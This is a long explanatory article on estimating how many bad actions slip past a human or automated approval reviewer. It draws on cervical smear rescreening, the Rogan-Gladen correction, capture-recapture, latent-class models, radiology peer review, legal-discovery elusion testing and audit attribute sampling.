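In *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review, and clinical risk criteria*, Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2008) tried three checks on the same 6,135 smears over a year. Routine screening alone had a sensitivity of 71.3%. Of the abnormal smears that routine screening missed, prescreening found 132, a review of negatives from patients with clinical risk factors found 32, and a 10% random review found seven. Prescreening every slide took twice as long as the 10% review and raised the laboratory's overall sensitivity to 92.2%. About a third of the slides it flagged were false alarms.

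Prescreening caught 132 errors and the random review caught seven, but the random review covered only a tenth of the negatives. Scaled up to all the negatives, its seven cases become 70. The published percentages imply that routine screening found about 450 abnormal smears and missed about 180. The random review would therefore have given a false negative proportion of about 13%, less than half the actual 28.7%. Seven cases are too few for a precise comparison, but a weak second reader would produce an underestimate like this.

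### A quick second look at every negative

Most British laboratories kept the second reading after the first but applied it to every negative slide. Castanon (2020), in *Technological advances*, reports that when the national programme began in 1999, every Welsh laboratory already gave a rapid second reading to all slides reported as normal or inadequate, as did 96% of laboratories in England. The recommended time was 60 seconds, but actual times varied between laboratories until the programme standardised them. At least two laboratories mixed in known positives to test their rapid readers.

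Schenck (2000), in *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing*, pooled 14 studies of rapid review and compared them with older results from full rescreening. Rapid review of all negative slides would find 4.7 times as many extra positives as full rescreening of 10% of them, and 7.9 times as many high-grade lesions. Full rescreening found about twice as many abnormalities per slide, but not enough to make up for leaving nine-tenths of the slides unread. Only about 9% of the suspicions raised by rapid review were confirmed.

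Gill rejects quick methods altogether, writing that they don't improve screening measurably or sustainably. Tavares and colleagues' results are strong evidence against this claim for a laboratory whose first screening misses more than a quarter of abnormal smears. In other laboratories the gain may be small. In Schenck and colleagues' pooled studies, only 2.8% of abnormal slides were found only by prescreening, with an interval that starts at zero.

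Rapid review is also a poor way to measure how many abnormalities first screening misses. In Schenck's analysis, it put the false negative rate of first screening at only 2.0%, which would mean a sensitivity of 98%. UK standards published in 2000 nevertheless relied on it. They set a target for first screening to find at least 90% of the abnormalities in the laboratory's final report after rapid review. A laboratory would have scored 100% if its rapid reviewers never found a missed abnormality. The sensitivity target was no longer mandatory in the 2013 edition.

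### Errors that later illness reveals

Some errors that both readers missed are found only when the patient becomes ill. US laboratories must therefore re-examine the previous five years of negative smears from any patient with a new high-grade lesion or cancer. The reviewer knows the later diagnosis, so these reviews have the same hindsight problem as radiologists' reviews of old scans.

A Polish audit, *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports preceding the diagnoses of invasive cervical cancer*, mixed 374 suspected misses with 866 randomly chosen slides, so the three expert pathologists who read them couldn't tell which patients had developed cancer. Suspect slides made up 30% of the pile, so they weren't rare. But laboratories had refused or failed to supply about 30% of the suspect slides. This kind of audit also leaves out women whose missed lesions healed or were caught at a later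 test, so it can't give an error rate for all negative smears.

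## Correcting the estimate for the second reviewer's mistakes

When the second reviewer misses bad actions, the estimated rate is too low, as happens in cervical rescreening. Flagging good actions by mistake makes it too high. A team that knows how often its reviewer makes each mistake can correct for both, but the correction widens the margin of error.

### False alarms among rare errors

Suppose the second reviewer in the running example has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%. If this reviewer judged all 48,500 approvals, they would flag 280 of the 400 bad ones and 481 of the 48,100 harmless ones. The 761 flags would make up 1.57% of approvals, almost twice the true rate of 0.82%, and only 37% of the flags would be correct.

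For this reviewer, false alarms and misses cancel out only when 3.2% of approvals are bad. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the general break-even point:

break-even rate = (1 − specificity) ÷ [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

The share of approvals flagged is too high an estimate below that rate and too low above it. Changes over time therefore look smaller than they are. If the true rate fell by about three-quarters, from 3.2% to 0.82%, the share this reviewer flags would only halve.

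### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by splitting the flags into real finds and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

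Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example this is (0.01569 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.00569 / 0.69, which is 0.82%.

The correction is exact only if the flagged rate is exact, but a sample of 1,000 would contain about 16 flags, give or take eight. Dividing by 0.69 increases that uncertainty, so the corrected estimate is 0.82% plus or minus 1.1 percentage points, a range that includes zero. In about one sample in 20, the reviewer would flag fewer than ten approvals, and the formula would give a negative rate. Teams usually report a negative result as zero, but it can be a sign that the assumed sensitivity or specificity is wrong.

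The divisor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who flags approvals at random. The formula cannot be used when J is 0, because the flags carry no information. If the reviewer found only 30% of bad approvals, about what cervical rescreeners managed, J would be 0.29 and the margin would grow to 2.4 points either way.

Rogan and Gladen's interval relies on a normal approximation, as the textbook formula does, and *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that it performs poorly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses an adjusted version that adds a few imaginary right and wrong verdicts to the data before calculating the interval.

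### Finding out how good the second reviewer is

The calculation so far treats the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity as known, but a team has to estimate them from approvals whose true status it has established another way. Errors in those estimates can matter more than the size of the main sample.

Edwards and colleagues give an example from an East African health survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from estimating the false positive rate from only 32 people. If the test had flagged none of them, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%, and if it had flagged two, the corrected rate would have been negative.

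The same thing happens with approvals. If the team in the running example estimates specificity from 500 harmless approvals and sensitivity from 50 bad ones, the margin grows from 1.1 to 1.7 points. Replacing the second reviewer with an equally accurate model that judges all 48,500 approvals would reduce it only to 1.3 points, because the uncertainty about specificity remains. Reducing it to 0.2 points would take about 20,000 approvals that the team already knew to be harmless.

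*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also works out how to divide the checking between the two kinds of item. By its formula, this team should use about 26 known harmless approvals for every known bad one. Sensitivity affects the estimate much less. If the team assumes 70% and the truth is 60%, the estimate falls only from 0.82% to 0.70%, whereas an error of half a point in specificity has a far larger effect:

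| True specificity | Share flagged | Corrected rate if the team assumes 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 2.06% | 1.54% |
| 99.0% | 1.57% | 0.82% |
| 99.5% | 1.07% | 0.11% |

This problem led to a public dispute during the Covid-19 pandemic. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and about 1.5% tested positive (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022, *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*). They estimated that the true infection rate was between 0.7% and 1.8%. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) widened this interval to 0.3% to 2.4%, mainly by allowing the test's accuracy to vary between laboratories. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* gives a plausible range for the test's specificity of 98.8% to 99.8%. If the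 specificity were 98.8%, false alarms alone would account for about 1.2 of the 1.5 percentage points.

The flagged rate does limit how low the specificity can be. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test*, a study of mass testing in Slovakia, assumes the worst case, in which every positive result is false. The share of positives is then the highest possible false-alarm rate, and the county with the lowest share gives the tightest limit. If a second reviewer flags 16 of 1,000 approvals, the upper confidence limit on the flagged rate is 2.6%, so the specificity is probably at least 97.4%. This bound rules out a careless reviewer, but it is much too loose to use in the correction.

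Specificity also depends on which items the reviewer judges. *From Alarms to Probabilities* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory where automatic detectors listen to refrigerator compressors and flag suspected faults. A trained reviewer listened again to recordings of 200 compressors that the detectors had passed, reached a decision on 195, and flagged 26 of those (13.3%). To measure the reviewer's own accuracy, the researchers used 50 deliberately difficult recordings, half of them from compressors built with faults on purpose. The reviewer reached a decision on 40 of these, flagging 19 of the 21 faulty compressors but also 11 of the 19 sound ones.

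A specificity of 42% can't be right for ordinary compressors, because the reviewer would then have flagged more than half of the passed ones, and the actual figure was 13.3%. Feng and colleagues instead assumed a false-alarm rate of 5% to 10%, which gives a true fault rate of 4% to 10%. But flagging 13.3% is compatible with any false-alarm rate from zero to 13.3%, and so with any true fault rate from about 15% down to zero. The reported range therefore mostly reflects the assumed false-alarm rate. A test on ordinary sound compressors would have been more useful here than one on difficult recordings.

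Using one set of error rates for two groups is riskiest when the aim is to compare them. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models grade other models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates produced a confident result in favour of the less accurate model. A second reviewer might likewise spot one first reviewer's bad approvals more easily than another's, so a team comparing first reviewers needs to measure J separately for each.

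### Checking every flag

Most of the extra uncertainty comes from false alarms, and there is a cheap way to remove those. A sample of 1,000 contains only about 16 flags, so an expert can adjudicate all of them. If the expert is always right, about six flags survive, or 0.58% of the sample. The team then divides by the second reviewer's sensitivity:

true rate = confirmed flags ÷ (approvals re-reviewed × sensitivity)

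This again gives 0.82%, but sixteen more judgements have narrowed the margin by 40%, to about 0.7 points. The team also no longer needs to know the specificity.

| What the team does with 1,000 re-reviews | Estimate | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the raw flags | 1.57% | 0.8 |
| Applies the Rogan-Gladen correction, with known error rates | 0.82% | 1.1 |
| Adjudicates the flags but doesn't correct for misses | 0.58% | 0.5 |
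| Adjudicates the flags and divides by sensitivity | 0.82% | 0.7 |
| Has a perfect second reviewer | 0.82% | 0.6 |

The adjudicator doesn't have to be perfect. If they upheld one false flag in 20, the estimate would rise only to 0.9%, because they judge about ten harmless approvals instead of 992.

The third row has the narrowest margin in the table, but its estimate is almost a third too low. Adjudication can only remove flags, so it never recovers the bad approvals that the second reviewer missed. *Another look at Emergency Department HIV screening in practice* describes the same problem in a hospital that tested 1,560 patients. A second test confirmed all 13 positive results, but nobody retested the negatives. The first test's sensitivity was 100% if it missed no infections and 32% if it missed 28.

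In principle, an expert could fill the gap by also adjudicating some unflagged approvals. In the running example, about 984 of the 1,000 are unflagged, and two or three of those are bad. An expert who checked a random 100 would have a 78% chance of finding no bad ones. If the expert did find one, it would count as about ten bad approvals, and the estimate would jump from 0.58% to nearly 1.6%. The team therefore needs either a very large check of unflagged approvals or a set of approvals that it already knows to be bad.

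### Estimating what two readers both missed

Capture-recapture is another way to estimate the number of missed bad approvals. Biologists developed it to count animals by catching some, marking them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Here, two readers independently judge the same approvals, and the overlap between the bad ones each finds gives an estimate of how many both missed.

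Suppose two readers judge 4,850 approvals, a tenth of the log, and adjudication removes their false alarms. Reader A finds 28 bad approvals, reader B finds 20, and 14 of these are the same. B therefore found half of A's 28. If B is equally likely to find the ones that A missed, B found half of all the bad approvals, so there are 40 in total:

estimated total = A's finds × B's finds ÷ finds in common = 28 × 20 / 14 = 40

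The two readers found 34 bad approvals between them, and an estimated six more were missed by both. The margin is about seven either way. A sample of 1,000 would be too small, because it would contain only about eight bad approvals. If reader A found six and reader B found four, the estimated total would fall from 12 to six if the overlap were four instead of two.

Public health researchers use capture-recapture to estimate how many cases of a disease their records miss. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* applies it to a sudden muscle weakness in children in one Italian region. Telephone surveillance gave a yearly rate of 0.54 cases per 100,000 children, and hospital records gave 2.72. The capture-recapture estimate from both sources was 3.84.

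The estimate is accurate only if every recorded case is real, a condition mentioned in the Italian study. If the readers make false alarms independently, the false alarms rarely coincide, so they add to each reader's finds but little to the overlap. Without adjudication, two readers with 99% specificity would each raise about 48 false alarms in 4,850 approvals, and the estimate would be about 360 instead of 40. Wildlife researchers have a milder version of this problem when they mistake one animal for two. In *Identification errors in camera-trap studies result in systematic population overestimation*, such mistakes raised the estimated size of a population of 16 by about a third, even when experts identified the animals.

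The estimate also assumes that the readers miss things independently, and they often don't. If the same bad approvals are obvious to both, their findings overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate comes out too low. Suppose there are still 40 bad approvals and the readers still find 28 and 20, but 18 of them are the same. The estimate falls to 31, only one more than the 30 they found between them. The calculation also misses bad approvals that neither reader could recognise, perhaps because the log leaves out the dangerous detail. As with cervical slides, the underestimate is likely to be large wherever both readers see the same record.

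Data from two reviewers alone can't show whether their findings are linked. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work in Norway, cites earlier work saying that the independence assumption can't be tested directly. It suggests that its own sources may have been linked, since a doctor who knows that the police are investigating a death at work is more likely to record it as one. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because checking whether sources are linked always requires an additional one. When the link is positive, as it probably is for two reviewers, the capture-recapture figure is best read as a minimum.

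### Inferring the truth from several verdicts

With three or more reviewers, a team can estimate the bad-approval rate and each reviewer's accuracy together, without an expert to determine which approvals were bad. Statisticians call this a latent-class model because each approval's true class (bad or harmless) is hidden. The best-known version is Dawid and Skene's.

The calculation starts with a guess, such as the majority verdict on each approval. Treating that guess as the truth gives a first estimate of each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. Those figures then give a better estimate of how likely each approval is to be bad, since a verdict from a reliable reviewer now counts for more. Software repeats the two steps until the figures stop changing. For each approval, it calculates

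P(bad | verdicts) = r × B ÷ [r × B + (1 − r) × H]

where r is the bad-approval rate, B is the chance of those verdicts if the approval is bad, and H is their chance if it is harmless. B and H are each the product of one probability per reviewer.

For three reviewers with 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and a bad-approval rate of 0.82%, the results are as follows:

| Verdicts | Chance that the approval is bad |
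|---|---|
| All three leave it unflagged | 0.02% |
| One flags it | 5% |
| Two flag it | 93% |

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the reviewers' errors are independent given the true class. If two reviewers tend to raise the same false alarms, the second flag adds little evidence, but the model still counts it as near-proof. Feng and colleagues found this with their factory detectors. When an impact detector and a sound classifier both flagged a compressor, the human reviewer agreed 21% of the time, about the same as for the impact detector alone (20%). Both detectors responded to knocks and to corrupted recordings. A third detector, for periodic noise, was right 40% of the time on its own.

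The opposite error occurs when all three reviewers overlook the same kind of bad approval. The model then classifies those approvals as harmless and overestimates each reviewer's sensitivity.

Three reviewers are also too few to test the assumption that their errors aren't linked. Their yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns: the bad-approval rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. It can usually fit the data exactly, so the fit can't show whether the assumption holds. With two reviewers there are five unknowns and only three independent numbers, so the team has to assume some of the values.

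### A simulation of radiology peer review

In *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard*, Äijö, Elgort and colleagues (2024) tested a latent-class method for radiology called the Bayesian Inter-Reviewer Agreement Rate (BIRAR). They simulated 100 radiologists who graded an abnormality, such as a torn knee ligament, as normal, moderate or severe. Each radiologist was wrong in 17% of cases. The reviewers also made mistakes, a third of them in 13% of cases, a third in 17% and a third in 22%.

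BIRAR first has three reviewers judge each of 300 scans to learn how often a disagreement means the first radiologist was wrong. For example, when a radiologist called a scan normal and the reviewer called it moderate, the model estimated a 60% chance that the reviewer was right, a 34% chance that the radiologist was right, and a 6% chance that both were wrong. The remaining scans get one review each, and the method counts each disagreement as a fraction of an error.

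| Method | Total reviews | Measured error rate minus true rate, in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer per scan | 9,000 | +9.4 | 0.7 to 18.8 |
| Majority of three | 9,000 | +2.9 | −10.6 to 20.1 |
| Majority of three, with three times the reviews | 27,000 | +3.2 | −5.0 to 12.0 |
| BIRAR | 9,000 | −0.6 | −5.6 to 4.8 |
| Perfect reviewer | 9,000 | 0.0 | −6.9 to 8.1 |

Single review gave a typical radiologist an error rate of about 26% instead of 17%, because it counted the reviewers' mistakes against the radiologist. Single review with better reviewers, who each had an error rate of 13%, still overstated the radiologist's rate by 9.4 points. Tripling the number of panel reviews narrowed the range of estimates but didn't remove the bias, because a panel's majority is sometimes wrong too.

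The simulation is good evidence that raw disagreement can greatly overstate errors, but weaker evidence that BIRAR would work in a hospital. According to the supplement to *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard*, BIRAR analyses the simulated data with a simplified version of the model that generated them. In both models, the radiologist's and reviewers' errors are independent once the true grade is fixed, so the simulation couldn't show what happens when reviewers tend to miss the same faint abnormality.

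BIRAR's range is also narrower than a perfect reviewer's, which is suspicious. The range is probably this narrow because BIRAR uses the whole group's error pattern to interpret each radiologist's disagreements, which pulls individual results towards the average. That helps when all 100 radiologists have the same error rate, as they did here, but in a real department it could make a poor radiologist look better and a good one look worse.

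Six of the seven researchers list Covera Health, a New York company, as an affiliation, and all seven report financial ties to it. The company has a pending patent application that names five of them. The researchers acknowledge that a simulation can't capture everything about real practice and recommend the method mainly for findings on which reviewers often disagree.

The simulated errors were also about 20 times as common as bad approvals in the running example. In that example, a sample of 300 approvals with three reviews each would include only two or three bad ones, far too few to estimate how often reviewers recognise them. Estimating a sensitivity of about 70% to within ten points takes roughly 80 bad approvals, and finding that many by random sampling would take about 9,800 approvals.

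## From the bad-approval rate to the miss rate in legal discovery

Even a perfectly corrected bad-approval rate doesn't measure what share of the bad actions the first reviewer stopped. Lawyers have the same problem with document searches and have argued about it in court. In discovery, each side of a US lawsuit must hand over the documents that are relevant to the other side's requests. A large case can involve millions of emails and files, so the side that holds them searches for the relevant ones and sets the rest aside, mostly unread. In an elusion test, someone then reads a random sample of the set-aside documents to estimate how many relevant ones the search missed.

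The lawyers' terms correspond closely to the ones used for approvals. Relevant documents are the equivalent of bad actions, because they are what the search is supposed to catch.

| Legal discovery | Checking approvals | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents | Bad actions | 500 |
| Documents set aside as irrelevant | Approved actions | 48,500 |
| Elusion: share of set-aside documents that are relevant | Bad-approval rate | 0.82% |
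| Recall: share of relevant documents that the search found | One minus the miss rate | 20% |
| Precision: share of documents marked relevant that really are | Share of rejected actions that were bad | 6.7% |

### Why low elusion can hide poor recall

Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, imagine a collection in which 1% of the documents are relevant and a search that finds none of them. Elusion, the share of unretrieved documents that are relevant, is only 1%, although recall is zero. They also describe a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals kept searching until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20%. Since 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, they had little reason to suspect they were missing so many.

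To turn elusion into recall, lawyers also need to know how many relevant documents the search found. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, from an association of e-discovery specialists, compares two searches that each set aside 100,000 documents. In both cases, a sample of 383 of those documents contains five relevant ones, which implies that the search missed between 400 and 3,000. Recall is between 91% and 99% for the search that found 30,000 relevant documents, but could be as low as 57% for the one that found 4,000.

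The same calculation works for approvals. Eight bad approvals in a random sample of 1,000 imply 388 among all 48,500, with an exact 95% interval from 168 to 761. If the first reviewer correctly rejected 100 bad actions, then

miss rate = bad approvals ÷ (bad approvals + bad actions rejected) = 388 / (388 + 100) = 80%

The interval for the miss rate runs from 63% (168 / 268) to 88% (761 / 861). A sample of 1,000 gives only a rough count of the bad approvals, but it is enough to show that this reviewer misses most bad actions. If the reviewer had caught 400 bad actions, the interval would run from 30% to 66%, and the result would be much less clear.

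### Why the rejections need a sample too

The log records the first reviewer's 1,500 rejections, but not that only 100 of the rejected actions were bad. Counting every rejection as a catch, as with the CDC's formula, would lower the apparent miss rate from 80% to 21%. The interval around the lower figure runs from 10% to 34%, far below the true rate, because it accounts for chance in the sample of approvals but not for the harmless rejections. The error also makes reviewers look better when they reject more harmless actions. Another 1,500 such rejections would lower the apparent miss rate to about 11%.

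Re-reviewing a random sample of the rejections solves this problem with fairly little work, because bad actions are about eight times as common among the rejections as among the approvals. A sample of 300 would contain about 20 bad actions, which implies 100 among all the rejections, give or take about 40. Allowing for chance in both samples, the miss rate is between about 60% and 90%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the sample of approvals, so re-reviewing more rejections wouldn't help much.

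### The elusion illusion

Many lawyers now search with technology-assisted review, or TAR. In its most common form, software ranks the documents, reviewers read those at the top, and their decisions retrain the software. The reviewers stop when few of the remaining high-ranked documents are relevant. This leaves three piles: documents they marked relevant, documents they marked irrelevant, and documents nobody read.

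An elusion test often covers only the unread pile. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* argues that this overstates recall because it assumes that people made no mistakes with the documents they did read. The article gives a hypothetical example with five million documents:

| Pile | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in the sample | Implied relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
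| Marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Unread | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

If only the unread pile is sampled, recall appears to be 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. If all three are sampled, it is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. The example is extreme because people wrongly marked 40% of the second pile as irrelevant. If they had been wrong about 10% of it, which Grossman and Cormack treat as a plausible rate, recall would be 59%, still well below 76%.

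There is also evidence from real cases. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, had ten barristers search 169,000 documents from an Irish lawsuit over a failed insurance company. An independent reviewer then judged samples from the different piles without knowing the earlier decisions. For one of the two software tools, they also ran the elusion test that its supplier recommended. ACEDS lists five of the resulting pairs of recall estimates:

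| Recall from the elusion test | Recall from blind samples of the piles |
|---|---|
| 94% | 65% |
| 91% | 55% |
| 89% | 69% |
| 67% | 42% |
| 40% | 24% |

These pairs may be among the worst, since the article presents them as examples of overestimation. Its author has also advised plaintiffs who wanted stricter tests, and two of the researchers, Grossman and Cormack, own the competing tool's trademark. Some of the gap is probably honest disagreement between reviewers. Grossman and Cormack say that two equally competent reviewers agree on only about 70% of the documents that either one marks relevant, so a good search may score no higher than 70% when someone else judges it. That could explain much of the difference between 94% and 65%, but a recall of 42% is too low for disagreement alone to explain.

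ACEDS reports a similar gap in a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. An elusion sample contained no relevant documents, so the software calculated recall as 100%. An expert's blind review of a random sample from the whole collection put recall at 64%, because reviewers had marked relevant documents as irrelevant.

### Sampling every pile

Grossman and Cormack recommend a test that covers every pile, which they adapted from an order in a lawsuit over the price of chicken. Someone draws 400 documents at random from those marked relevant, 400 from those marked irrelevant and 1,600 from the unread ones. If the lawyers used keywords to exclude documents before the review began, another 1,600 come from those. An expert on the case judges the shuffled sample, and the results are scaled up to the size of each pile:

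recall = F ÷ (F + M + U)

F is the estimated number of relevant documents among those marked relevant, M the number among those marked irrelevant, and U the number among those nobody read. The side that ran the search then gives its opponent the recall estimate, copies of any relevant sampled documents it hadn't already handed over (except legally privileged ones), and a table showing each sampled document's pile and the expert's verdict.

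The unread pile gets the largest sample because relevant documents are rarest there. Even so, if all 1,600 sampled documents are irrelevant, up to 0.23% of the pile could still be relevant. In a pile of four million, that is 9,200 documents.

If software approves some actions without asking anyone, those actions form a third pile. The checkpoint then stops a bad action only if the software refers it to a person and that person rejects it. If each step succeeds 85% of the time, the checkpoint stops 72% of bad actions, but a team that tested only the person would report 85%.

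### What courts have required

*Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2018) settled a dispute in *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*, a drug-pricing case. The two sides had agreed to search for documents by keyword but disagreed about how to check the results. Mallinckrodt offered to discuss more keywords if the plaintiffs had reason to believe documents were missing. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the documents that matched no keyword.

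Judge Johnston ordered the sample, with a confidence level of 95% and a margin of error of two percentage points. Mallinckrodt had to hand over any relevant documents in it, and the two sides then had to discuss whether to do more. The judge reasoned that lawyers must certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry, and that sampling helps support that claim. The company said sampling would be expensive but gave no evidence. The judge set no maximum for elusion, and the sample didn't cover documents that matched a keyword but that a lawyer wrongly rejected.

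The test in *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a patent case, did cover those documents. Favro's *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* describes an earlier order that required Deal Genius to sample both the emails that matched no search term and those its reviewers had rejected, and to hand over any relevant ones. Deal Genius also had to disclose how many emails it had set aside, how many it had sampled, and how many of those it handed over. The two sides then had seven days to discuss further searches.

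Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of 590,706 set-aside emails and found two relevant ones, or 0.08%. Favro, a specialist the court had appointed to handle such disputes, applied this rate to a later count of 662,502 emails and estimated that about 530 were relevant. The exact confidence interval runs from about 70 to 2,000. Deal Genius had handed over only 54 documents in its latest production, so missing a few hundred would matter.

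O2COOL then asked for one more search, which found 28 documents, all of them relevant. None of the 28 had been in the sample, which Favro thought cast doubt on the elusion test. But a random sample of that size would miss all 28 about 89% of the time, and 28 is well within the estimated total. His other criticism is stronger. Deal Genius had collected two employees' entire mailboxes, including years that the case didn't cover, and the extra emails lowered the elusion rate without reducing the number of relevant documents missed. Thousands of trivial approvals, such as commands that list files, would lower a bad-approval rate in the same way. Favro ordered Deal Genius to review another 50 documents from a second search and hand over the relevant ones.

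More recent orders have asked for samples from every pile. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) describes a case about insulin prices. Express Scripts wanted to exclude documents that had been through quality control from its elusion test. Judge Singh worried that the recall figures would be unreliable and ordered a sample from the full collection. She accepted the company's target of at least 70% recall but did not make it binding. She also declined, for the time being, to make the company reveal which pile each sampled document came from. According to ACEDS, the court in a case against Uber also rejected a test based on an elusion sample alone.

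*Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* (2018), a note on the Rockford case by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, points out that none of these rates reflects how important the missed documents are. Five missed copies of a newsletter affect the rates more than one missed confession does. A team checking approvals should therefore report what the bad approvals were as well as how many it found.

### The argument over 2,400 documents

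The samples in both Illinois cases follow a convention that 2,400 documents give a margin of error of two percentage points. Like the sample size of 385 in many sampling plans, 2,400 is based on an expected rate of 50%. Grossman and Cormack call the reasoning specious. In Deal Genius's case, that margin was about 24 times the estimated rate. Grossman and Cormack's own protocol still uses 2,400 documents when there are no keyword exclusions, because lawyers are used to reading that many, but it divides them among the piles.

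ACEDS suggests working backwards from the recall the lawyers need to show. If a search found 4,000 relevant documents and the target is 75% recall, the search can have missed at most 1,333. In a set-aside pile of 100,000, that is an elusion rate of 1.33%. Finding no more than seven relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 is enough to show that the rate is lower. The calculation assumes that people marked every document correctly, so it has the weakness described above.

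In the running example, where 100 bad actions were caught, a miss rate of 25% means that only 33 of the 48,500 approvals can be bad, or 0.07%. Showing that the bad-approval rate is that low would require re-reviewing a sample of about 4,400 approvals and finding no bad ones.

Dimm, in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, prefers to sample from the whole collection until the sample contains enough relevant documents, and then count how many of them the search had found. With 400 relevant documents, the margin of error on recall is about five percentage points. But if only 1% of documents are relevant, finding 400 takes about 40,000 reviews, which in the running example would be four-fifths of all the proposed actions.

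To reduce the work, Dimm divides the test into stages. With a threshold of 75% recall, the first stage stops once the sample contains 25 relevant documents. The search passes if it had found at least 24 of them and fails if it had found 14 or fewer. Any number in between leads to a larger sample, with limits set to keep the overall risk of a wrong decision low. The first reviewer in the running example would almost certainly fail at the first stage, having caught only about five of the 25 bad actions. Reaching those 25 would take about 2,500 re-reviews, drawn from both approvals and rejections.

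### Hiding which pile a document came from

Reviewers who know that every document in the sample came from the set-aside pile may expect to find nothing relevant. Some may also hope for that result, since each relevant document makes their own side's search look worse. Dimm points out that if a test allows no relevant documents in the sample, one borderline decision can reverse its result. A stricter or looser idea of relevance distorts recall less when the sample comes from the whole collection, because it then affects the found documents as well as the missed ones.

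Grossman and Cormack therefore insist that the expert see the documents in random order, without the earlier decisions or the software's scores. They cite research in which even the order of the documents influenced people's judgements. Neither Illinois court order required these precautions. Mixing the piles requires more reading, which is partly why some lawyers prefer a plain elusion test.

Mixing rejections into the approvals adds only a modest amount of reading, because the team needs a sample of rejections anyway. Shuffling 300 rejections into 1,000 approvals would also raise the share of bad actions the second reviewer sees from 0.8% to about 2.2%. To hide the first reviewer's decision, the team has to remove both the decision and everything that happened after it from the record, because the second reviewer can tell from a command's output that someone approved it.

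## Attribute sampling of approvals in financial audits

Auditors usually examine a company's approvals to decide whether a control worked well enough all year for them to rely on it. This is a narrower question than the one lawyers ask when they test a document search, which is how much the search missed. A control is a step that prevents or catches errors, such as a manager's approval of each invoice before the company pays it. If the approvals worked, the auditor can check fewer of the payments directly.

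This question has a yes-or-no answer, so the auditor only needs to show that the control failed less often than some limit, not estimate how often it failed. A sample of a few dozen invoices may be enough. Auditors call the method attribute sampling, because each sampled invoice either has an attribute, such as a manager's signature, or lacks it. An invoice that lacks it is a deviation, and it counts the same whether the invoice is for $50 or $5 million.

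### Setting up the test

The AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the main US association of accountants, goes through the steps in order. The arithmetic behind its sample sizes hasn't changed since.

The auditor starts by defining a deviation as a departure from the company's own procedure. If staff have to stamp every paid invoice "Paid", a paid invoice without the stamp is a deviation. The AICPA rejects vaguer definitions such as "lack of effective cancellation of supporting documents", because the company never prescribed "effective cancellation". The auditor can also ignore parts of a procedure that don't matter for the audit. If a purchase order needs four approvals but the auditor relies on only one of them, the absence of the other three doesn't count as a deviation.

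An auditor has to sample from a population in which the failure could appear. To test whether a company bills everything it ships, for example, the auditor has to sample shipments, because a sample of bills can't include a shipment that nobody billed. Similarly, to test whether managers approved every payment, the auditor has to sample payments, because a list of approved invoices leaves out any payment made without approval.

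The period is normally the whole financial year, but auditors often start work before it ends. In one of the AICPA's examples, a company has issued invoices 1 to 10,000 in ten months and the auditor expects another 2,500 by year-end. The auditor draws numbers between 1 and 12,500, tests the selected invoices that already exist, and tests the rest after the company issues them. If the company issues more than 12,500, the extra invoices need a separate check because they had no chance of being selected.

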